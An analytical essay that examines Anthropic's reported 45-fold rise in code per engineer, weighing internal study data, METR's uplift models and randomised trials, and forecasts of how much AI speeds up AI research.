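金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese financial news site, attributes both S-1 figures to an amended version of the filing. It describes the first as the amount of code each engineer contributed to the codebase per day, which supports reading the 45-fold figure as a volume of code. This description also makes throwaway scripts an unlikely explanation, because a script run once and deleted never enters a codebase. Experimental code remains a possible explanation, because researchers often save it in shared repositories without merging it into a product. A count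 of everything in those repositories could be much larger than June's count of merged lines.

In the second quarter, Claude's share was 80%, so other sources accounted for 1.6 of the 8 units. In the third, its share was "over 90%". At exactly 90%, other sources would account for 4.5 of the 45 units, nearly three times as much. That rise may not be real, because Claude's share could have been about 96%, which would keep the other sources at 1.6. A wider definition would also explain the rise, because it would include human-written experiments and generated files that the June count had left out. The share data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

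Removing the cap on large changes could greatly increase the total number of lines. If 100 changes add up to 10,000 lines with the largest counted as 1,000, the total without the cap would be 5.6 times as high if that change actually contained 47,000 lines. A copied library or an automatic rewrite of a program can easily be that long. But companies copied libraries in 2024 as well, and Anthropic would presumably have removed the cap from that year's data too, so the multiple would rise only if giant changes had become a larger part of the total since then. That is plausible with agents, but neither Anthropic's essay nor the coverage of the S-1 addresses it.

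The denominator could also have changed from active contributors to engineers. As with "contributions", the wording is weak evidence of a change, because Anthropic already used "engineers" in June, when its chart divided by active contributors. But such a change would raise the average if Anthropic still counted code written by people who aren't engineers. WorkOS reports that designers, a chief of staff and a finance employee on Cherny's team all ship code.

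The size of the increase depends on how many such people there were in each year. If there were 1.1 active contributors per engineer in 2024 and 2 in 2026, dividing by engineers would raise the 2024 average by a tenth and double the 2026 average, so the multiple would rise about 1.8-fold. Explaining the whole step from 8 to 45 would require more than six contributors per engineer in 2026. At that ratio, fewer than 900 of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had in September could have been engineers, even if every employee had contributed code.

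None of these changes has to be large if several happened together. Suppose the multiple for the complete second quarter was 8.8, and output then grew 2.3-fold, as it had in the first quarter of the year. The June method would then give about 20, still a remarkable rise for one quarter. If a wider definition and a narrower denominator each raised that by half, the multiple would be 45.5. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the second-quarter multiple under the rules it used in the S-1.

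## Anthropic's study of its own employees

The October 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues, four researchers at Anthropic, covers work and hiring across the company and includes another count of code per engineer. It also compares individual engineers before and after they took up coding agents. None of the company's headline multiples is based on such a comparison. The study relies mostly on company records, whereas Anthropic's 2025 staff survey asked employees to estimate their own gains.

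### Commits per engineer since December 2025

The researchers combined employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, Slack activity, a staff survey, interviewers' scorecards and 17 interviews with employees. 박정환's detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), points out that the researchers published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers criticized the report's release shortly before the share sale and questioned its motives and framing.

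The researchers measured engineers' output by counting commits, or saved sets of edits. They set the December 2025 level to 100 and drew a smoothed curve through the data. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, gives the latest value as 5.1 times the December level. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's wording, "5x their velocity as 6 months ago", so the last measurement probably dates from about June 2026. Smoothing stops one busy week from distorting the curve, but the curve is least reliable at the end, where there is no later data to include in the smoothing.

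Dominguez would discount this number more than any other in the study. One good reason is that commit totals depend heavily on working habits. Ten commits of 40 lines contain as much code as two commits of 200 lines.

### The same engineers before and after adoption

Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so roughly two thirds of its employees were new. These new employees may have been better with agents than existing ones. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that mentions of AI tools in interviewers' notes on technical candidates rose from about 5% to about 15% between 2024 and 2026. An average across all engineers could therefore rise because of who joined, even if existing engineers didn't change how they worked.

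To deal with this, the researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not. An engineer's adoption date was the first month with at least five agent sessions. The statistical model, known as two-way fixed effects, can be written as:

*output = person + month + b × adopted + error*

The "person" term is each engineer's usual output, and the "month" term is whatever raised or lowered everyone's output that month, such as a deadline or a holiday. "Adopted" is 0 before an engineer's adoption date and 1 from then on, so *b* is the extra output associated with adoption.

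For example, suppose one engineer adopts agents in February and another doesn't adopt them at all:

| | Lines a day in January | Lines a day in April | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adopts in February | 100 | 260 | +160 |
| Does not adopt | 60 | 90 | +30 |

The estimate of *b* is 160 − 30, or 130 lines a day. The model compares changes, not levels, so the first engineer's higher initial productivity doesn't affect the estimate. Neither does the number of engineers the company hired in the meantime.

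박정환 reports that the amount of code added rose sharply after adoption, which a change in commit habits alone would not explain. 华尔街见闻 describes the rise as fast and statistically significant but doesn't give its size, and a 20% rise can be just as significant as a fivefold one.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026), a much larger study, followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft while the company rolled out Claude Code and a similar tool in early 2026. Adopters merged only about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Anthropic's engineers may use agents far more heavily, and code volume can rise faster than pull requests. Still, the Microsoft result is a reason not to assume that adoption alone explains a fivefold rise.

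#### Better models, keener adopters and different work

The month term removes only changes that affect adopters and non-adopters equally. A better model mostly helps the people who use agents, so its effect is included in *b*. An engineer who adopted agents in January and had a stronger model by April would show the gain from both.

Some evidence suggests that having an agent matters more than which model it uses. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, summarizes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard on the export-control order that switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. For about two and a half weeks, developers went back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8, and merged pull requests at nearly the same rate. Adopting an agent had changed that rate far more. But the interruption was short, and merging also depends on how quickly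 people review code, so developers could have written less code without merging less.

Keen employees adopting first is harder to correct for. The person term removes a constant difference between keen and reluctant engineers, but not a difference in how fast they were already improving. The definition of adoption adds to the problem, because an engineer who starts a large coding project will probably run more agent sessions that month and cross the threshold of five. Some of the project's output would then look like an effect of adoption. Token Runner quotes the researchers' warning that "tool adoption is not random".

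*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), a later Anthropic study that shares two authors with this one, shows why random assignment is valuable. Social scientists who had chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't. When Anthropic randomly gave 400 non-users access to Claude Code, they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group over six months, but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, and unlike the employee study, the comparison of volunteers did not follow the same people before and after adoption. But the trial suggests that some of the apparent benefit of an agent comes from the kind of person who adopts it early.

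The 74 non-adopters are also an unusual comparison group. 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告* (2026) reports that employees felt pressure to move fast and use Claude for everything. Engineers who held out may have had work poorly suited to agents, and that work may not have been growing anyway. They may also have spent more time reviewing the adopters' code, in which case the model's estimate of the adopters' gain would include the non-adopters' lost output.

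The method could also underestimate the gain, because part of the estimate can come from comparing late adopters with early ones. If the early adopters are still getting faster, the late adopters' gain will look smaller than it is.

Finally, the design can't separate doing the same work faster from moving to work that takes more code. Dominguez describes fleets of agents at Anthropic writing missing tests, maintaining infrastructure code and translating whole codebases. These jobs can be valuable, but they produce far more lines than finding a subtle fault in a training run. An engineer who moved from finding such faults to translating codebases would show a large rise in output.

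The researchers also checked whether agents wrote worse code. They compared agents' code with code the same engineer wrote by hand in the same month and directory, and found no significant difference in how much colleagues deleted or reverted within 90 days. This makes it less likely that the agents' extra code was mostly disposable. However, code written after July 18 was less than 90 days old when the study came out, so the check could cover little of the quarter behind the 45-fold figure.

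### Six agent hours for every human hour

By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour that Anthropic's employees worked. This ratio counts only interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs. If one agent starts several helper agents, the researchers add up all the agents' hours. They include the time an agent spends running tools, such as a test suite, and leave out any wait longer than 30 minutes. They calculate the human hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

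At six to one, the average employee's agents ran for 240 hours a week, equivalent to six agents running throughout the working week or 1.4 running day and night. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to 1, or 760 hours a week per person. Both ratios are means, so a few people with hundreds of agents could account for much of the total. The six-to-one ratio also assumes a 40-hour week, and would fall to 4.8 to one if employees worked 50 hours.

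An agent hour differs from an hour of human labour. An agent can write in a minute what would take a person all morning, then spend 20 minutes running tests. Ten helpers searching the same files for an hour count as ten hours, even if one would have found the answer. A faster model could lower the ratio by doing the same work in fewer hours. So the ratio mainly reflects how heavily employees run agents, and can't be converted into code or productivity.

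It is also unclear for how much of the six hours the agents were active. 华尔街见闻 reports that agents spend about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person. If the count includes waits shorter than 30 minutes, and they make up 80% of it, the agents were active for 1.2 hours per human hour. If it excludes all waiting, they were active for six hours per human hour and their sessions were open for 30. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead gives 80% as the share of session *delays* that come from waiting for people. That would be a much weaker claim, since it could be true even if sessions had very few delays.

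### More text than people can read

The researchers concluded that human attention now limits how much use the company gets out of its agents. As an illustration, they estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They converted the agents' output from tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, at 0.75 words per token and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results by department:

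| Department | Reading time per person per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

Wilmers and colleagues put the reading time at about half the work week across the non-technical departments. For engineers and researchers, it is 424 hours, which corresponds to about 6.4 million words. Someone reading for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of that.

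Nobody needs to read all of this, because much of an agent's output is probably notes, failed attempts and routine messages. If 1% of the engineers' total were merged code, reading that part would take about four hours a week. That assumes a speed of 250 words a minute, which is typical for ordinary prose, and checking code for mistakes is much slower. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much reviewing people have to do, but it shows that they must be selective.

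Choosing what to read is itself work, which one engineer compared to looking after children who make the same fuss over a juice box as over a cut finger. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, sees this as a failure of coordination, because the agents don't know what the engineer is doing or which request is urgent. Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Agents that sit idle 80% of the time might be a serious waste, or they might matter no more than an unused printer.

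Employees have responded by building systems to manage their agents. The researchers call this "meta-work", and it includes writing plans for groups of agents, having one agent review another, and building dashboards to monitor them. An automated classifier, run on a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, classed 10% of interactive sessions as meta-work in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. In the infrastructure group the share was 29%. The 22% is a share of sessions, which can last two minutes or all day, though Bot Mutiny gives it as a share of employees' time.

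Some of the work of managing the agents that write code probably adds to the code count. A monitoring dashboard is software, for example. Dominguez also reports that the number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. If employees save these in shared repositories, each new instruction could count as a contribution.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar limit in data from 718 companies outside Anthropic. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose less because review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If the same is true at Anthropic, the amount of code written will have grown by a larger multiple than the amount of finished software.

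### Contracts, deals and other counts

The study also gives output per person for several other jobs. Dominguez reports these multiples of the December 2025 level:

| Job | What the researchers counted | Multiple |
|---|---|---:|
| Engineer | Commits | 5.1 |
| Data scientist | Queries | 3.1 |
| Legal employee | Contracts | 3.1 |
| Salesperson | Deals | 1.7 |
| Recruiter | Hires | 1.4 |

A closed deal or signed contract is closer to what the company wants than a commit is, because someone outside the company has to agree to it. An agent can't raise the number of deals by splitting one into five. The two largest multiples for finished outcomes, 3.1 for contracts and 1.7 for deals, are well below the multiple for commits. This fits the idea that counts of intermediate steps exaggerate progress, though agents may also be better at programming than at selling.

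These results also have problems. Demand for Anthropic's models was soaring, so salespeople would probably have closed more deals even without agents. More customers also mean more contracts, many of which may be standard and take little work. The researchers found that sales representatives closed more deals after adopting agents, which is better evidence than the overall rise. Two account executives had useful gains, but far less than a doubling. One estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of their earlier tasks, and the other was talking to 30% more customers.

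### How the 5.1-fold rise relates to the 45-fold figure

The study counts commits and starts from December 2025, while the S-1 probably counts code volume and starts from 2024. Anthropic's June chart allows a rough link between the two, because it puts lines per person in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times the 2024 level.

If the average commit stayed the same length after December, a 5.1-fold rise in commits over six months would bring code volume to about 13 times the 2024 level by June. That rise is about 31% a month, and two more months at that pace, to the middle of the third quarter, would bring the multiple to about 22. It would reach 45 only if the average commit had also doubled in length.

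The jump from 8 to 45 over the summer is easier to believe if output was already growing by nearly a third every month, as the commit data suggest. The doubling in commit length is harder to accept. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the incomplete second quarter of 2026, lines per person rose only 3.2-fold, from 2.5 to 8. If commits rose 5.1-fold over about the same time, the average commit became more than a third shorter. Some of that difference may come from the dates, the cap on large changes or the June chart's use of active contributors instead of engineers. Even so, the two series give no evidence that commits were getting longer.

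A different denominator could explain part of the remaining gap, though the study's staffing figures help limit how much. Technical staff fell from 61% of employees to 56%. 凤凰网 reports that the company attributes this partly to growth in its business departments and partly to coding tools that let non-technical employees build their own software. If the S-1 divided everyone's code by the number of technical staff rather than by the number of contributors, the average would rise by at most a factor of 1.8, even if every employee contributed code, and probably by much less in practice. The limit would be higher if "engineers" are only some of the technical staff.

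The change in hiring has a smaller effect. Junior employees fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% of all technical staff to 14%. If juniors contribute less code than their colleagues, a smaller share of them raises the average. But even if they contributed none and everyone else's output stayed constant, the average would rise by only 9%, because other staff went from 79% of the total to 86%.

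Slower hiring could also raise the per-engineer figure by keeping the number of engineers lower than it would have been. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 client companies, found a similar pattern of few layoffs and reduced hiring. At Anthropic, however, the number of technical hires kept rising. If the company had employed 20% more engineers and produced the same amount of code, a multiple of 45 would have been 37.5.

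## METR's estimate of research output from code volume

Writing code is only part of what engineers and researchers do, so a rise in code is weak evidence by itself of how much more they achieve. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimated how much more researchers at Anthropic get done in total if they produce eight times as much code, the increase Anthropic had reported the month before. Kwa concluded that they probably get more than twice as much done, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. The note was published more than three months before the S-1, but anyone can put 45 into the same equations.

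Kwa calls this quantity "serial researcher uplift". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains it with a hypothetical choice. Suppose a company could either keep AI or give it up and have its staff work X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would be indifferent. Having X times as many employees would be much less useful, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. The uplift also differs from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, because people would never have started some of that work by hand.

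### From code to output

A researcher might spend half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. The effect of 45 times as much code on this person's output depends on how well code can replace the other work.

Perhaps code can't replace planning at all. If every experiment needs exactly 200 lines of code and an hour of planning, a researcher who has used 45 times as much code must have run 45 times as many experiments. Output is then 45 times as high, but only because the researcher also did 45 times as much planning. Without the extra planning, the extra code would have been useless.

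More realistically, code can replace some of the other work. A researcher can ask an agent for a program that tries all 20 settings instead of spending a day working out which is most promising. The researcher can get more done without more planning, but research output rises by less than the amount of code does.

The simplest formula for this case is the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists often use to combine labour and machinery:

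*output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)*

The number *s*, between 0 and 1, represents how much code matters to research output. If *s* is 0.5 and other work is unchanged, the output multiple is the square root of the code multiple. An eightfold rise in code therefore gives 2.8 times the output, and a 45-fold rise gives 6.7 times.

In this formula, *s* is also the share of time that a sensible researcher would spend coding, and that share stays the same however fast coding becomes. Kwa set it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, but was quite unsure about it. The table illustrates how much the choice of *s* matters in the formula, and its figures are not findings about Anthropic.

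| Rise in code | Output if *s* = 0.3 | Output if *s* = 0.5 | Output if *s* = 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 times | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 45 times, each line worth a quarter as much (11.25) | 2.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 45 times, each line worth the same | 3.1 | 6.7 | 14.4 |

A 45-fold rise in code volume has about the same effect on research output for someone who used to spend 30% of the week coding as an eightfold rise has for someone who spent half the week coding. The S-1 figure is for engineers, who may have spent more of their time coding than researchers did.

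### Amdahl's law and the fixed workload

Many programmers would expect a much lower answer because of Amdahl's law, a rule the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for computers that split a job between processors. If a share *p* of a job becomes *k* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

*1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)*

Suppose a project takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.8. If coding becomes 45 times as fast, the project takes 20.4 hours, a speedup of 1.96. Even instant coding would leave the other 20 hours, so the project can go at most twice as fast.

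The two formulas give different results because they describe different responses to faster coding. Under Amdahl's law, the researcher finishes the same project sooner and starts another like it. Under Cobb–Douglas, the researcher still codes for 20 hours a week and uses the extra code to do the work differently.

The eightfold figure is evidence against the assumption of a fixed workload. If every project needed as much code as before, people could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. Kwa makes the same point about the fixed-proportions case. With a fixed workload, an eightfold rise would require AI to have also made the other work at least four times as fast, and a 45-fold rise at least 22.5 times as fast.

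This doesn't prove that the additional code was useful. It could be padding, or belong to projects that nobody would have started if they had to write the code by hand. In that case, Amdahl's law might still describe the important work fairly well, and much of the additional code would be optional.

### Kwa's more general models

Cobb–Douglas fixes how easily code replaces other work. Kwa also used a more general formula, constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which lets this vary. The elasticity, σ, is 0 if code and other work must stay in fixed proportion, 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case, and higher if they replace each other more easily.

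If *g* is how much faster an hour of coding has become, the uplift *U* and the observed rise in code *M* are:

*U = [s × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ − 1))*

*M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)*

Nobody outside Anthropic can observe *g* directly, but the company published *M*. Kwa therefore set *M* to 8 and *s* to 0.5 and solved for the uplift at different values of σ. The estimated uplift hardly changed (second column of the next table).

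This is because two effects nearly cancel. If code easily replaces other work, extra code is very useful, but researchers also move most of their time into coding. With σ at 2, they would spend 83% of their time on it and need to be only 4.8 times as fast per hour to produce eight times as much code. If code is a poor replacement, they move most of their time to other work. With σ at 0.5, they would spend only 17% of their time coding and be 23 times as fast per hour to produce the same amount of code. The uplift is 2.9 in the first case and 2.75 in the second.

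The close agreement is a mathematical coincidence. The effects cancel almost exactly when the rise in code is near *e*², or about 7.4, and Anthropic happened to report 8. At 45 they no longer do:

| σ | Uplift from 8 times the code (Kwa) | Uplift from 45 times the code | Coding speed needed for 45 | Time spent coding at 45 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 550× | 4% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 4.9 | 116× | 19% |
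| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45× | 50% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 23× | 96% |

The last three columns apply Kwa's formulas to the S-1 figure and are again only illustrations. They show that the larger number is much less informative about uplift. Someone who accepted the figure of 8 could ignore σ, but with 45 the uplift estimate could be anywhere from under 4 to over 12, depending on σ.

Some of these rows are hard to believe. Kwa rejected values of σ well below 0.5 partly because σ = 0.3 would mean that Anthropic's researchers spent only 3.5% of their time coding. The first row's 4% for 45 is hardly better, so it fails by the same standard. The last row would leave less than two hours of a 40-hour week for everything except code. As Kwa suggests, records of how people spend their time would help narrow the range.

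The first two models treat all code alike, although agents probably help less with difficult, important code than with routine scripts. Kwa's third model therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work. It assumes neither kind substitutes well for the other, and that high-stakes coding speeds up by only the cube root of the low-stakes speedup. If researchers previously split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in total code means low-stakes coding became 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times. The uplift is then 2.49, and it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits Kwa found plausible.

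All three models therefore give an uplift above 2 for an eightfold rise, as long as a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025. For a 45-fold rise, the third model gives an uplift of about 4.4 to 4.8. But with an equal split, low-stakes coding would have to be 300 times as fast as before, so it is doubtful that those lines are comparable with the old ones.

### How much the extra lines are worth

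The assumption about the value of a line of code is the weakest part of the argument, and much of Kwa's note discusses ways it could be wrong. For example, AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa's rough central estimate, from METR's early-2025 experiment, is 1.83 times as many. That would reduce the figure of 8 to about 4.4, and the model with two kinds of code would then give an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

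Wordier code is a less convincing explanation for the later growth, because AI was already writing most of the code. Suppose AI uses twice as many lines as a person for the same result. Then 100 lines of code are equivalent to 60 human-written lines when AI writes 80 of them, and to 50 when it writes them all. Moving from 80% to 100% therefore inflates the count by only another 20%, while Anthropic's figure went from 8 to 45. The inflation could be larger if the models became wordier, or if people stopped reading the code and let it bloat.

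Low-value code is a bigger problem. Kwa suggests a lower limit on its value, based on the speedup people at METR get on such tasks, which is mostly less than 25-fold. If an agent does 25 hours of ordinary coding in one hour, and someone thinks that hour is just worth spending, the result should be worth at least one hour of ordinary coding, which makes the code worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code.

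Even with this limit, the extra code could add very little. If 2 of the 8 units were ordinary code and the other 6 were each worth a twenty-fifth as much, the total would be worth 2.24 units, for an uplift of 1.5 under Cobb–Douglas. If 2 of 45 units were ordinary and the rest were discounted at the same rate, the total would be worth 3.72 units and the uplift would be 1.9, so a 45-fold rise doesn't guarantee an uplift of 2 either.

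Redwood Research had taken a similar view in October 2025, guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. A reader objected that engineers are responsible for what they merge, so the quality of merged code would have had to fall a lot. But well-written code can still do something that hardly matters.

People may also write code because they enjoy it. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, so if they build tools for fun, his equations will overstate how valuable those tools are. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets better, whereas wordiness should inflate the count by a more constant factor. This is another reason to discount 45 more heavily than 8.

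Others at METR disagreed with Kwa, and the note includes one dissent from Nate Rush. Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible, but thought Kwa had changed their mind too much because of a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5 than 8 and "the argument falls apart". An increase of 2.5 gives an uplift of only 1.6 under Cobb–Douglas. Applying the same two discounts to 45 would leave 15, and an uplift of 3.9, but there's no good reason to think the discounts stayed the same.

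Rush was also more worried than Kwa about whose output the figure describes. Anthropic's chart covers everyone who contributes code, including people who build products for customers. Kwa accepts that if the gains were mostly in jobs outside research, research would have sped up by less.

Kwa also gives reasons the uplift might be higher. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb–Douglas estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's simple extrapolation put code output at over ten times the old level by the end of June.

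### From a researcher's output to the pace of research

Making researchers twice as productive does not double the pace of AI research, because they also need computing power (compute) to test their ideas. Redwood Research models the pace of research on algorithms with another Cobb–Douglas formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. It attributes roughly two thirds of overall AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs.

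The next table puts three of the earlier results through both steps, assuming that AI affects only labour. These are illustrations too.

| Rise in code, with *s* = 0.5 | Researcher uplift | Pace of algorithmic research | Pace of overall AI progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 45 times, each line worth a quarter as much | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 45 times, each line worth the same | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

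Even if every line is as valuable as before, a 45-fold rise in code speeds up progress only by a factor of about 2.2. Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give factors of 1.5 and 2.9 respectively.

The difference between uplift and pace also helps explain why Kwa's estimate looked so high beside Anthropic's. In April 2026, the company said AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa thought the estimate and Anthropic's statement could both be true. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling the pace of algorithmic research takes an uplift of about 3.5, and doubling overall progress takes about 5.3.

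At the time of the April statement, Redwood Research guessed that the uplift was about 1.55 for all technical staff and 1.75 for research engineering alone. Kwa later estimated 2.5. Some of the difference could be real growth, since Anthropic's models and code output both improved between April and July.

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research moved closer to a factor of 2 over the summer. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the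 company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed it already.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

A newer estimate came on November 10 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. This figure measures the effect on overall progress, so it is comparable to the last column of the table above, not to Kwa's 2.5.

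The number comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI caused 80% of the increase in pace, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. Using 80% as an exponent instead gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

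The doubling is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The estimate also depends on models outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate. METR had more evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative.

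The benchmark comparison measures what the models can do, not how much code they write, so wordy programs and abandoned scripts don't inflate it. Lifland and colleagues also forecast when AI will be able to replace human researchers. They use trends in employees' self-reports, research skill and the share of tasks that AI has automated, rather than lines of code or pull requests. No published estimate of uplift seems to start from the 45-fold figure.

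The group hadn't relied on the eightfold figure in August either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast. The estimate drew on surveys, a METR study and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In Kwa's Cobb–Douglas model, by contrast, eight times the code means coding is eight times as fast. If both numbers describe the same work, the August estimate implies that eight new lines are worth about two old ones.

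In their own model, the chance of an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 or more by November was also less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive of the group. So the August estimate may have been too low.

#### What the estimate implies for the value of a line

Running the earlier calculation backwards shows how much useful code the 1.7 would require. Under Redwood Research's formula, 1.7 corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 3.7. If *s* is 0.5 and there is no help with other work, that uplift requires 13.6 times as much useful code. The 45-fold figure would be consistent with this if a line in the third quarter of 2026 were worth about 30% of a line in 2024.

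Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a higher uplift from the same METR assessment. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, reasons that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter about equally in finding those improvements, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates an uplift of roughly 10.

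At face value, 45 times the code gives 6.7, in the middle of Cotra's first range. To reach 10, AI would also have to make the other work about 2.2 times as fast. On this view the code needs no discount, though two uncertain calculations can easily agree by chance.

Cotra and the AI Futures Project both accept that AI caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more experiment compute to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli argues that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

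Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic got a speedup of about 2 from more labour without running short of compute. Davidson takes this to rule out the strongest claims about compute as a bottleneck, though not the possibility that it becomes one later. If experiment compute grew along with labour, the speedup is much weaker evidence that more labour can speed up research without more compute.

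The assumption about experiment compute has a large effect on the implied value of code. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling overall progress requires an uplift of 5.3 if experiment compute stays on its old path, but 2.5 if it rises by the same factor as labour. With *s* at 0.5, an uplift of 2.5 requires 6.25 times as much useful code. Each of the 45 units in the S-1 figure would then be worth about 14% of a unit from 2024.

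## Timed trials, transcripts and developers' own estimates

Kwa estimated the effect on a researcher's output from the amount of code. METR has also tried to measure more directly how much time AI saves, by timing developers with and without it, analysing records of their Claude Code sessions, and asking them how much they think they gain. The results range from a slowdown to a 13-fold saving. Most of them are for tools older than those Anthropic's engineers used in the third quarter of 2026.

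### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised trial of coding tools, which ran from February to June 2025. The participants were 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The average project had 1.1 million lines of code, and the average participant had worked on their project for five years.

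Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their own working times, and most recorded their screens.

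Anthropic's before-and-after comparison of its own engineers had no random assignment like the trial's coin flip, because those engineers chose when to adopt agents. Developers in the trial also defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so writing more lines for the same task would not make them look faster, as it could if output were measured by counting code.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and needed 19% more time when they could use AI. The confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39%. Simply comparing the average times gives 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

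The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

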